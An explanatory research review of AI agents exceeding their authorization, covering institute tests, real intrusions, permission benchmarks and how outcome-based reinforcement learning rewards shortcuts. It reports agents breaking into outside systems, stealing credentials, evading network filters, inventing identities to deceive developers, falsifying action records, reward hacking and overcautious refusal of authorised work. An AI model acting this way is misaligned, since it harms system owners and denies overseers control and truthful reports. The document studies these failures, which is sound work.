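In some runs, the agent overstepped after misconfigured prompts led it to believe wrongly that the task had no solution within its scope. In others, it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended and overstepped anyway. AISI said at the time that it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

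The institute published follow-up experiments on October 23. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the test as a simulation and ran the model in it. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in other models.

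According to The Indian Express, the researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall.

Anthropic analyzed the same incident separately. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic found severe overreach and dishonesty.

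An obvious objection to AISI's experiments is that the people in them are simulated, and the model may have noticed. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that evaluators should still treat such behavior as important evidence of a fault in the model. Their reply is persuasive here because the original agent had behaved the same way toward real people.

An unambiguous line stopped Mythos 5 in the PyPI case, but telling it the truth had no effect in AISI's experiments. The reason for this difference is less clear, though the position of the information may matter. Anthropic put its line in the latest output the model had seen, while AISI changed a summary of earlier events. In another Anthropic experiment, a reminder of the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when placed immediately before the model's next step, and in 40% when placed three turns earlier.

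### The simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI's second study, published on September 28, simulated everything, including the internet targets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results. AISI tested Astra before OpenAI released it, again with the cyber classifiers switched off.

| Model | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack outside the scope |
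|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI then changed the instructions to limit Astra to a list of local systems, but it still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. This is hard to explain as a misunderstanding, because the instructions stated the limit.

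Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. Asking showed that Astra knew it might not be allowed to attack. The reply was vague, and a person might also have read it as permission. But even an explicit yes would not have authorized attacks on real targets, since they would have belonged to strangers.

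AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, meaning that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. The 29.2% is therefore not an estimate of what Astra would do on the real internet, though AISI thinks it possible that Astra would attempt such an attack there.

OpenAI ranks the two models in the opposite order. In its safety overview for Astra, it reports that the model was significantly less likely than Sol to take steps such as unauthorized transactions, excessive access or getting around controls in realistic browsing and office settings. Both results could be correct, because OpenAI was describing ordinary computer work, while AISI had told its agents to hack something and had removed the filters that would normally stop them.

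### Government sites and a filtered connection

In late September, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened both public and non-public files, Help Net Security reports. The Associated Press reported the same month that OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had probed US government sites. Probing a site does not always mean entering it, so some of the US cases may not have involved unauthorized access.

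Also in September, the Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a September 20 training run got past a filter on its internet connection and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped the run. An agent that has to work around a filter has more reason to suspect a deliberate limit than one that finds an open connection, but this agent could still have mistaken the block for a fault.

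### Which cases can be sorted

The accounts differ a good deal in how much they reveal about the agent's reasoning.

| Case | What the agent took the target to be | When it stopped | Account | Mistake or shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 and the company with a matching name | Real, but part of the exercise | It continued after recognizing that the company was real | Anthropic | Careless mistake |
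| Research model and the cloud application | Simulated, until late in the run | When it concluded that the target was real | Anthropic | Mistake, with biased reasoning |
| Mythos 5 and the PyPI package | Simulated, despite strong evidence | When the session timed out | Anthropic | Between the two |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Not yet analyzed in depth | Not stated | Anthropic | Unknown |
| OpenAI model and the website with a matching name | Part of the simulation, according to OpenAI | Not stated | OpenAI, partly from Irregular | Probably a mistake |
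| Mythos 5 and the GitHub project | Uncertain; often simulated in later experiments | When AISI ended the runs | AISI and Anthropic | Probably a shortcut |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's test | Not stated | Not stated | AISI and OpenAI | Unknown |
| OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal | Not stated | Not stated | Albanese, through Help Net Security | Unknown |
| OpenAI agents and US government sites | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI, through the Associated Press | Unknown |
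| OpenAI agent and the internet filter | Not stated | When OpenAI stopped the run | OpenAI, through the Press Trust of India | Unknown |

The verdict on the GitHub project depends mainly on later experiments rather than on the agent's reasoning at the time. Two other facts also support it. The prompt had named the networks in scope, and the agent acted as if someone might object: it invented people to get its code approved, then tidied up the evidence when challenged. This behavior is not conclusive, because an agent playing an attacker in what it thought was a game might do the same.

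The PyPI case fits neither description well, and it shows a practical problem with judging an agent's intentions from its reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the chain of thought for signs of sabotage and extreme recklessness. They caught the other incidents it had studied closely but missed this one. Mythos 5 had repeatedly claimed that it was in a simulation, and the monitor also treated the situation as simulated. Anthropic's separate monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behavior.

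In a simulated capture-the-flag test that could be solved only by leaving its stated scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right, so the test can't show whether they would also mistake a real company's systems for a simulation.

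## How agents decide whether they may use what they can reach

An agent has to judge whether it is allowed to use a system, as well as whether the system is real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that the company it was attacking was real but misjudged whether it was allowed to attack it. In ordinary work, almost everything an agent can reach is real and belongs to somebody, so it constantly has to judge whether it has permission.

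### From an opening to a decision

Suppose the agent repairing the invoicing program isn't sure what some of the totals should be. While looking around the server, it finds a folder called "finance-archive" that opens without a password and holds last year's corrected invoices. Checking the program against them would be much quicker than working through the tax rules.

The agent should ask whether its task covers using this opening. The engineer's instruction doesn't mention the archive, so the agent must look for permission elsewhere, such as in any standing instructions in the project about which data to use. The folder evidently belongs to the finance department, so the engineer may have no right to give anyone access, and its name suggests it is meant for finance staff. But the folder isn't locked, and the company's programmers may check their work against it all the time.

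These signs don't carry equal weight. A clear instruction from someone entitled to give it should settle whether the agent may use the access. A lock is good evidence of a limit, but people forget to lock things, so the absence of one is poor evidence of permission. Unwritten custom can justify a lot, but a new agent knows very little about the company's customs.

The agent then opens the folder, asks someone, or works without it. Asking makes most sense when the signs conflict and a mistake would be hard to undo. The agent also has to ask someone who can decide, so here the engineer would probably pass the question to finance. If nobody answers, the agent can work through the tax rules and mention the archive when it reports back.

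A sound decision would take account of all this, but a language model needn't go through it in this order, or at all.

### Where the judgment can fail

An agent may never consider whether it is allowed to use what it can reach. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a user asked an agent running Gemini 3.8 Flash to find this quarter's target figure in its workspace. The agent listed the running programs, searched the home directory outside its workspace and read a private finance file there. It was still looking when it ran out of steps. This looks more like a widening search than a decision to break a rule.

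Another agent may consider whether it is allowed to use something, but treat working access as permission. Claude Opus 4.6 did this, in effect, when it used a colleague's GitHub token because the token was valid. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, recreated a similar situation using 100 real coding sessions from a public dataset. They cut each session off partway and had a second model play the user and the computer for up to three more exchanges. In the continuation, GitHub rejected the agent's own credential, and a named colleague's valid one was in a nearby file. The agent misused the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of the 100 sessions, depending on the model, with DeepSeek V4 Pro doing so most often.

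An agent can also treat the lack of a prohibition as permission, as o1-preview seems to have done when it edited the chess board. Or it may recognize a limit and override it, as an early version of Mythos Preview did when it wrote a script to approve requests that a person was supposed to approve.

The last two failures can look identical until somebody states the rule. In another of Lim and Neo's situations, the agent had to edit a file that the computer reported was read-only. GPT-5.6 Terra got around the lock more often than the other two models. The researchers then added an explicit ban to the project's standing instructions. Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro entirely stopped bypassing the lock, which suggests they had assumed nobody would mind. Kimi K3 continued to bypass it. It may sometimes have overlooked the ban, but the other two models evidently noticed it.

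These results are more convincing than most simulated ones because the agents seldom seemed to suspect a test. None of the 900 agents stated that it was being tested, and five were unsure. When a judging model compared the continuations with other real sessions, it picked the continuation as the real one 42% of the time, almost the same rate as for the original sessions (43%). An agent could still have noticed the test without writing that down.

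### What the agents at Hugging Face recognized

The transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in help show which of these failures occurred in a real intrusion. Wijk and colleagues used language models to search the transcripts for statements indicating whether the agents understood that they were doing something unintended. They found strong evidence that agents often said so. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." They saw no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task.

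This check covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. At the 95% confidence level, if none of 30 randomly chosen agents thought the attack was intended, the true share could still be nearly 10%. With 10 agents, it could be about 26%. The investigators drew these samples from the roughly 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked for signs of the intrusion, so the finding describes agents close to the attack. The classifiers may also have missed some statements.

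The agents that wrote about scope mostly recognized that the task did not cover Hugging Face's servers. One acknowledged that exploiting outside infrastructure went beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An agent does not gain permission to go beyond its scope because the task is impossible or because other agents are doing it.

Some agents looked to one another for permission. The agents on the message board had developed a convention of posting "HOLD" or "VETO" to stop others from interfering with shared equipment. One agent that obtained credentials for a cloud service noted that no one had posted a hold on them, and took this to mean that it was free to find out what they gave access to. Another posted a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived. Both agents treated silence as consent,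 although no agent on the board had any right to consent.

The main problem in this incident was breaking the limit after recognizing it. The problem may be different elsewhere, since Opus 4.7 hardly ever checked whether its target was in scope.

### Declining, objecting and reporting

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part. It worked out that another agent was probably behind an account uploading malicious datasets, judged the activity malicious and decided to stay away from it.

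A second agent in the attack had a key that would have let it restart or delete machines that Hugging Face was using. It decided not to restart or delete them because doing so was outside its task and raised serious ethical risks, but it kept using its stolen Hugging Face credentials.

In the third case, an agent found that it could reach email credentials from the rented machine the agents had taken over. It considered sending the owner of a private dataset a polite email asking for access. In case this counted as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, it first asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email for that reason, and the first agent obeyed.

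The agent that issued the veto had the same name as the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials and uploaded the first malicious dataset. It evidently considered deceiving a person off limits, but not breaking into a company's servers. The episode also shows that an agent in the middle of an attack could still accept a plain no, at least from another agent and about a step it already doubted.

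These three anecdotes do not give a refusal rate, because an agent that lost interest in Hugging Face without saying so would have left nothing for a classifier to find. But hundreds of agents joined the attack, and the investigators concluded that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did.

Reporting was even rarer. The investigators searched all of their transcripts, at least 285, for agents that considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating, or tried to. The search returned 10 hits, of which 3 to 6 were real examples and the rest were false positives. None of the agents in the real examples went on to alert anyone.

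According to the model that analyzed these cases, some agents decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. One that had recognized a massive security breach wrote, "We can notify? No user." None of them searched for a way to report, though some raised the alarm on the message board, where the readers were other agents. One agent called for urgent containment there after seeing a private key in some logs.

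The agents had a point about the missing user, since OpenAI had left them to run for days with nobody to talk to. Writing to Hugging Face would have required internet access they were not supposed to have. But an agent could have stopped and described the breach in its final answer, presumably without any extra access.

### Whether the written reasoning moved the agent

All of this relies on the agents' chains of thought, and the reasons a model writes there may not be what causes its behavior.

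The statements about scope are fairly good evidence that the agents had the relevant information. An agent that writes that the user authorized only the target server has worked that out, whatever it does next. The agents were probably not writing these statements for show, since the statements would have counted against them with any reader. They also apparently did not expect the scorer to read their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents put great effort into falsifying the records of their actions but did not seem interested in manipulating their chains of thought.

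The reasons the agents gave for continuing are weaker evidence. The agent that mentioned its impossible task and its peers may have continued because of them, or it may have produced a justification for something it would have done anyway. Researchers can test this by removing the stated reason and running the agent again to see whether its behavior changes. Anthropic did something like this with Mythos 5 in the PyPI case, and found that stronger evidence changed what the model said about its target far more than it changed what the model did. Wijk and colleagues could not run such experiments on the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it to researchers.

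A related test is to ask a model whether an action is permitted and then give it a task in which it could take that action. Pochampally (2026) did this in *DelegationBench* with ten models and 48 short scenarios about matters such as files, calendars and purchases. In the judging version, the model read a proposed action and chose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In the acting version, it received the same assignment with simulated tools it could use freely. Every model stopped to ask the user less often when it was acting. One model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

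Part of the drop may occur because a model shown a proposed action is prompted to judge it, while a model doing the task itself has to recognize without prompting that there is something to decide. Some of the agents may never have considered the question. The wording of the question also matters. When Pochampally presented the same judgments in five equivalent formats, one model's rate of choosing to act varied by 52.5 percentage points. On either explanation, a model's answers to questions about permission are a poor guide to what it will do during a task.

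Pochampally cites similar findings about harmful actions. Tang and colleagues found in 2025 that agents that recognized a command as dangerous when asked directly still took risky actions during a task. In 2026, Chen and colleagues found that models could label an action as one to block and still prefer to take it.

Having a model reason more does not reliably reduce overstepping either. Zhang and colleagues ran every task at low and high reasoning effort, and agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. The change ranged from a drop of 5.9 percentage points to a rise of 5.6, depending on the model and harness, but none of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

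### Taking the permitted route when there is one

If an agent oversteps only when it has no other way to finish a task, the cause might be desperation more than poor judgment. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, tried to rule this out by building 648 tasks that each had a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut. In one example, the user asks for a follow-up email and supplies the contact details. The agent can write the email from those details alone, or it can also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve it. Nobody tells it to search them, but the results of its permitted steps contain realistic detail that makes the extra step look natural.

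| Model | Completed the task | Overstepped | Completed it without overstepping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Across all 13 models, those that completed more tasks generally overstepped more, but the weaker models did not necessarily have better judgment. Llama 4 Maverick rarely overstepped because it did very little at all, which is a common problem in measuring restraint. Results from a more elaborate harness that plans before it acts were misleading in a similar way. The harness cut overstepping by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 61% to 8%, but among the runs that stayed within bounds, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%.

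The most common fault was collecting data the task did not require, usually in the first half of the run. The agents may have gathered whatever could be useful before considering whose it was, although Cao and colleagues note that their comparison cannot establish the cause.

The percentages are high partly by design. The researchers kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took one of the planned shortcuts, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has the highest rate in the table, was one of the two models they used for those trials. They describe the result as a stress test. For about 86% of the tasks they analyzed, at least one run reached the goal without overstepping, so most of the shortcuts were avoidable. But a person who checked 20 of the tasks found the permitted route workable in only 70% of them, so some agents may have faced a harder choice than the researchers intended.

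Agents make a similar mistake when they choose between tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports that agents commonly pick a more powerful tool than the job requires, and do so more often after a weaker tool has temporarily failed. A temporary failure is a reason to retry the weaker tool, but it has no bearing on whether the agent may use the stronger one.

Some of this may happen because the agent can't see how powerful a tool is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 544 scenarios of the same kind. Adding each tool's privilege level to its description reduced the choice of overpowered tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, which was half the original rate. Irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect, so the models were responding to the content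 of the label. Even with the label, plenty of agents still chose the overpowered tool.

### The cost of asking too much

An agent could avoid nearly all of these mistakes by asking about every step, but that would save the user little work. Pochampally therefore also counted unnecessary questions as errors. Three computer-science students judged what the agent should do in each of 156 scenarios, and at least two of them agreed on 149.

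| Model | Acted when most of the students would not | Held back when most of them would act |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite acted too readily least often and held back most often, which suggests some trade-off between the two errors. But GPT-OSS-20B acted too readily more often than any other model and also held back more than most, so a model can do badly without consistently leaning towards either error. The students are also an imperfect standard, since they were unanimous on only 79 of the scenarios.

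The models were stricter than the students about actions the user hadn't asked for. In 12 pairs of scenarios, the proposed action stayed the same, but in one version the user asked for it and in the other the user asked for something narrower, such as a review of the calendar when the action was to move a meeting. Each model chose the action at least 78 percentage points less often when the user hadn't asked for it. The students' votes for acting fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%, and in 8 of the 12 cases most of them would still have acted.

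Pochampally mentions two other sets of tests that found excessive caution. In AgentBoundary, models were good at blocking unauthorized actions but often refused authorized ones that looked risky. In SteerBench-Work, when models misjudged a proposed action, they held up authorized work far more often than they let unsafe work through. Both results suggest that models judge permission partly by how alarming an action looks. This is a poor guide, since deleting an old cache can look alarming even when it is allowed, and reading a colleague's mail without permission can look like routine research.

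Agents seem to struggle mainly with unwritten limits. When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit rules, they scored between 97.3% and 100% on making the right decision. With an explicit rule, agents don't have to guess what is allowed, but Kimi K3's behavior with the locked file shows that a rule is not always enough.

Agents that consult the user before finishing a task may be less likely to exceed their authorization. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents could consult a simulated user, who rejected any proposal outside the authorization. Agents did so before finishing in 31.8% of runs, and they exceeded their authorization in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, but it may partly reflect the kind of task that prompts an agent to ask. Models that consulted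 the user more often did not always overstep less. Claude Sonnet 5 consulted the user most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%. But in a set of matched tasks that put ordinary, non-malicious pressure on the agent, Sonnet 5 overstepped in 25.1% of runs and Gemini in 21.6%.

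## How training on outcomes rewards crossing a boundary

Agents may disregard permission partly because of how developers train them. Outcome-based reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat every step of a successful attempt, including any unauthorized use of a system.

### One crossing among sixteen attempts

Many developers use a group-normalized method such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares each attempt with the rest of the group. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the formula:

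advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the steps of an attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. An advantage further from zero causes a larger change. If every reward is 0 or 1 and a share p of the attempts succeed, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)).

Suppose the invoicing agent gets 16 attempts in training, but the tests need a tax table from a server that has broken down. Fifteen attempts fail and earn 0. In the remaining attempt, the agent finds a finance manager's password, copies the table from the finance department's server, passes the tests and earns 1. The mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is √(0.0625 × 0.9375), or about 0.242. The successful attempt has an advantage of about +3.87, and each failed attempt has an advantage of about −0.26.

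Training strengthens only the attempt that used the manager's password. In some of the fifteen failures, the agent may have correctly stopped and reported that the server was down. Those attempts also get −0.26, so training makes an honest report slightly less likely.

| Sixteen attempts at one task | Mean | Standard deviation | Each success | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest route broken, one success by out-of-scope access | 0.0625 | 0.242 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
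| Sound task, eight honest successes | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| Honest route broken, no successes | 0 | 0 | None | 0 |

Training reinforces the out-of-scope success almost four times as strongly as an honest success on the sound task. The broken task has less influence overall, because its positive advantages add up to 3.87, compared with 8 for the sound task. A few broken tasks among thousands of sound ones would therefore not dominate training, but they would still reinforce out-of-scope actions.

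Part of the imbalance comes from dividing by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) says that this division gives extra weight to very hard and very easy tasks, and that leaving it out removes the bias. The out-of-scope success would then get 0.94 and each honest success 0.5. Training would still strengthen only the out-of-scope attempt on the broken task, because the fault is in the reward rather than the formula.

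These numbers illustrate a common method. OpenAI has not disclosed the algorithm it used to train the models that broke into Hugging Face.

A model learns nothing from a broken task until one attempt gets around the obstacle, as the last row of the table shows. After that, training may use the task more often. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of training agents that concentrates on tasks they solve only occasionally. For most types of task, 20% of the attempts go to tasks that the model has never solved and 60% to current tasks that it has solved at least once. Among those solved tasks, one that the model solved in one of its last eight attempts is about 80 times as likely to be chosen as one it solved in all eight.

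Giving an agent more practice at hard tasks it is beginning to master is a sensible way to turn a lucky success into a reliable skill. But a broken task that the agent had once completed by a forbidden route would look the same, so the agent would get more practice at that too.

In one of the same researchers' early runs, agents that were supposed to write new software features sometimes copied the reference solution from files left in their environment. They did this in 12.33% of all attempts and 42.84% of the rewarded ones, so attempts that involved copying were about five times as likely to earn a reward as those that didn't. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes similar behavior in another training run, where agents took the solution from a project's version history or downloaded it.

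Most of this was copying leaked answers, and it is doubtful whether reading a file in the agent's own workspace counts as out-of-scope access. But the scorer would have rewarded an answer obtained through unauthorized access just the same.

Developers can correct the reward if they catch the shortcut in time. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a grader that resets the reward of a confirmed hack to zero before the training program calculates the group's statistics. In the invoicing example, all sixteen attempts would then have earned 0, and the agent would have learned nothing from the broken task. The correction doesn't affect hacks that the grader misses.

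### What OpenAI found in its training runs

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found attempts in which out-of-scope access had earned a reward.

In one attempt, an agent copied the hidden software it was supposed to recreate. The agent could send inputs to the original and compare the outputs with its own. It found a flaw in this setup that let it write files into the environment where the original was stored, and it used that access to reach the code.

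In another, the agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular "updated" time. The site's interface had no way to set that time. After searching its environment widely, the agent found that its browser was running with full administrator rights. It used the browser to give itself the same rights, then got into the relevant program and changed the time. The post now matched the instruction, so the agent received its reward.

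The second case closely resembles the broken task in the calculation. OpenAI does not say how many other attempts at this task succeeded, so an outsider can't work out how strongly training reinforced the behavior. The company says the unstable infrastructure and subtle configuration mistakes that break tasks are hard to eliminate from training on such a large scale. On May 8, for instance, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it could not open because it had no internet access. It tried to get them by exploiting the package server, but failed.

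OpenAI also reports that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one run behind the main research model, agents increasingly probed off-limits infrastructure, particularly when an expected tool or internet connection was missing or broken. OpenAI says one habit the model developed in training was using the package server to reach the internet. Agents running on this model started the July message board, and their training had overlapped with the period when the server hosted an earlier message board and also gave access to the internet.

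This is direct evidence that some out-of-scope access earned a reward, and OpenAI had little reason to invent such an unflattering explanation. The evidence that those rewards caused the later behavior is weaker. OpenAI did the review itself after the incident, when it already knew what it was looking for. The rise in probing comes from part of a single run, and the company has not published a comparison run of the same model trained without rewards for out-of-scope access. The model may have probed more because it was getting better at finding openings, or because later tasks were harder. Wijk and colleagues could not determine the cause because their investigation did not cover the training.

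### Signs of the habit in finished models

Outsiders usually see a model only after training, so they have to infer what it learned from how it behaves in tests. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) notes in a footnote that a model receives no reward for its score on METR's tests. If it cheats on them anyway, that suggests cheating was rewarded in training and the habit carried over.

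METR found that OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually reward hacked in every run. METR suggests o3 may have reward hacked more on RE-Bench because it could see the entire scoring function there, but the tasks may also have been harder, and the harness was different.

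Misunderstanding the user doesn't fully explain this behavior. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans fitted the user's intentions, it answered "no" every time. Telling o3 what was intended didn't help much. On one task, it planned a hack in 80% of runs with the original prompt and 95% when told to use only methods the designer had probably intended, according to figures reproduced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026). METR ran each prompt only 20 times, so the difference is three runs and doesn't show that the instruction made hacking more likely.

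On another task, the agent often assumed that the answers were stored within its reach and wrote code to read them, but no answers were stored there. METR still counted this as reward hacking because it looked like something a model might have learned by hacking in training. An agent that took shortcuts only after finding useful ones would not have written this code.

People taking the same tests were paid more for higher scores, yet METR knows of only one who hacked them in a similar way. However, people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

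*Tmax* (2026) describes a smaller case involving an agent the researchers had trained themselves. The agent was supposed to break a cipher by analyzing it, but instead read the secret key from the cipher program. It wrote that this was cheating and that it needed to fix it, then noted that the task didn't prohibit access to the key, and submitted the answer. o1-preview had reasoned similarly about the chess board. The cipher attempt scored 0, and a light check of the agent's runs found only one other clear case. This shows that a trained agent can behave this way, but not that training made it do so.

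A model could also learn, more generally, to aim for whatever the scorer will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) compares this problem to an older video game experiment, in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, and the two behaviors look identical until somebody moves the coin. Similarly, a model that aims for reward behaves just like one that aims to do the task properly, as long as the scorer rewards only proper work.

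To separate the two, the researchers trained models on invented documents that changed their beliefs about what the scorer rewards, so that those beliefs conflicted with what users or developers wanted. They did this with versions of o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. According to the abstract in Apollo Research's *All Science Papers*, these versions often chose what they believed the scorer rewarded over what users or developers wanted on coding and alignment tasks, and did so more as training went on. A model with this tendency would have a reason to use a forbidden system whenever it expected the scorer to accept the result. The released o3 had further training, so the result does not show how strong the tendency was in that model.

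Reinforcement learning does not always produce hacking, even when the scoring has flaws. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, reports in *Investigating reward hacking* that it could not get high rates of hacking from any training run it could feasibly study. *Countdown-Code* (2026) argues that an otherwise well-behaved model can start hacking if its rewards are imperfect and the optimization pressure is strong enough. These results are compatible, since training can't reinforce a hack that the model never tries, and the model may never try one in a small or short run.

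### Telling the model that the hack is allowed

Training that rewards a shortcut may also make a model less willing to respect other limits. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published in November 2025, Anthropic researchers trained models on coding tasks with exploitable scoring. The models learned to exploit the scoring, then misbehaved in unrelated settings, for example by sabotaging safety research. Telling the models during training that these exploits were acceptable largely prevented the misbehavior from spreading.

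Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the main result with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model that anyone can download. They altered the tests for 103 programming problems so that correct programs would fail. In the model's instructions, they described two possible hacks: ending the program before the tests ran, or writing in the expected answers. For comparison, they also trained the model on a version with the loopholes closed.

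By the end of training, the models that had learned to hack did so almost every time. They also scored higher on tests of other misconduct. In one test, the model could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a monitoring system, and in another it could frame a colleague to gain more influence. These scores did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack.

In other runs, the model had the same problems and rewards but was told that hacking was considered "aligned behavior in this case". These models still learned to hack, but their scores for other misconduct were very similar to those of models that never learned to hack. Another group, whose misconduct tests Jose and Stastny adapted, had found no measurable benefit from such a statement in the models it trained. The effect may therefore depend on the model or the set-up.

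The statement apparently has to be present during the training itself. Jose and Stastny also gave the model about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws, then trained it to hack without the statement. The model spoke well of hacking when asked, but after the training it behaved worse than models that had not seen the documents.

In these experiments, if the developer tells a model that it may exploit the tests, the exploit is authorized. The scorer rewards the exploit either way, but only the model without permission appears to learn something broader from it. This suggests that rewarding unauthorized access could do more harm than rewarding the same technique in an exercise that allows it.

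The experiments don't test that directly. The hacks took place within a programming exercise and didn't involve anyone else's systems, and the later tests measured blackmail and deception, not whether the model would use a stranger's password. Jose and Stastny also had to tell the model how to hack, while the agents in OpenAI's training found their own methods. The results show that rewarding a shortcut can affect a model's behavior in other situations, but not how much such rewards contributed to the Hugging Face attack.

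### Persistence and tool use as the cause

Reinforcement learning also teaches agents to persist and to use tools well, which is what developers want. Out-of-scope access could be a by-product of these skills. An agent that keeps trying and is skilled with computers will eventually find a system that was left unsecured, even if it has never been rewarded for entering one. OpenAI's o1-preview hacked the chess game unprompted, while GPT-4o did not. This difference fits an explanation based on general skills as well as one based on rewarded shortcuts.

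OpenAI's account of how its agents began leaving messages for one another partly supports the by-product explanation. The company trains its models to collaborate through an official tool, and believes that agents generalized from this to improvised channels, such as notes in shared storage. If so, the agents got the idea from permitted behavior. But OpenAI also says that training then reinforced the use of improvised channels. In one run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

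A case from the Chinese company Alibaba is harder to explain as a result of rewarding unauthorized access. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on the company's ROME model, describes how a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from Alibaba's training servers. The researchers first suspected an outside intruder or a configuration mistake, but they traced the traffic to an agent in training. It had probed the internal network, opened a hidden connection to an outside address and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. The agent's instructions did not request any of these actions, and it did not need them to complete its tasks.

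The researchers call these acts "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. That fits the explanation that they are by-products of persistence, although cryptocurrency mining fits less well because it did not help the agent finish its task. Reward could still have played a part. If an agent mined cryptocurrency and also passed its tests, training would have made it more likely to do both. The researchers do not say whether those attempts earned a reward.

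A developer could test the two explanations by repairing the broken tasks and no longer rewarding out-of-scope access. If those rewards are the main cause, such access should become rarer, or at least stop increasing, even as the agent gets better at difficult work. If it is a by-product of skill and persistence, it should keep increasing as the agent gains more of both.

The two explanations also predict different behavior on tasks that an agent can complete honestly. An agent that has learned that forbidden routes earn rewards should sometimes take one even when the honest route works, or look for one that doesn't exist. An agent that is merely persistent has little reason to do either until it gets stuck. o3's search for answers that did not exist therefore favors the explanation based on rewards. The tests by Cao and colleagues, in which agents often overstepped on tasks that had a permitted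 solution, also favor it, but less clearly. Many of those agents were collecting extra data to improve their work, which could also be a sign of too much enthusiasm.

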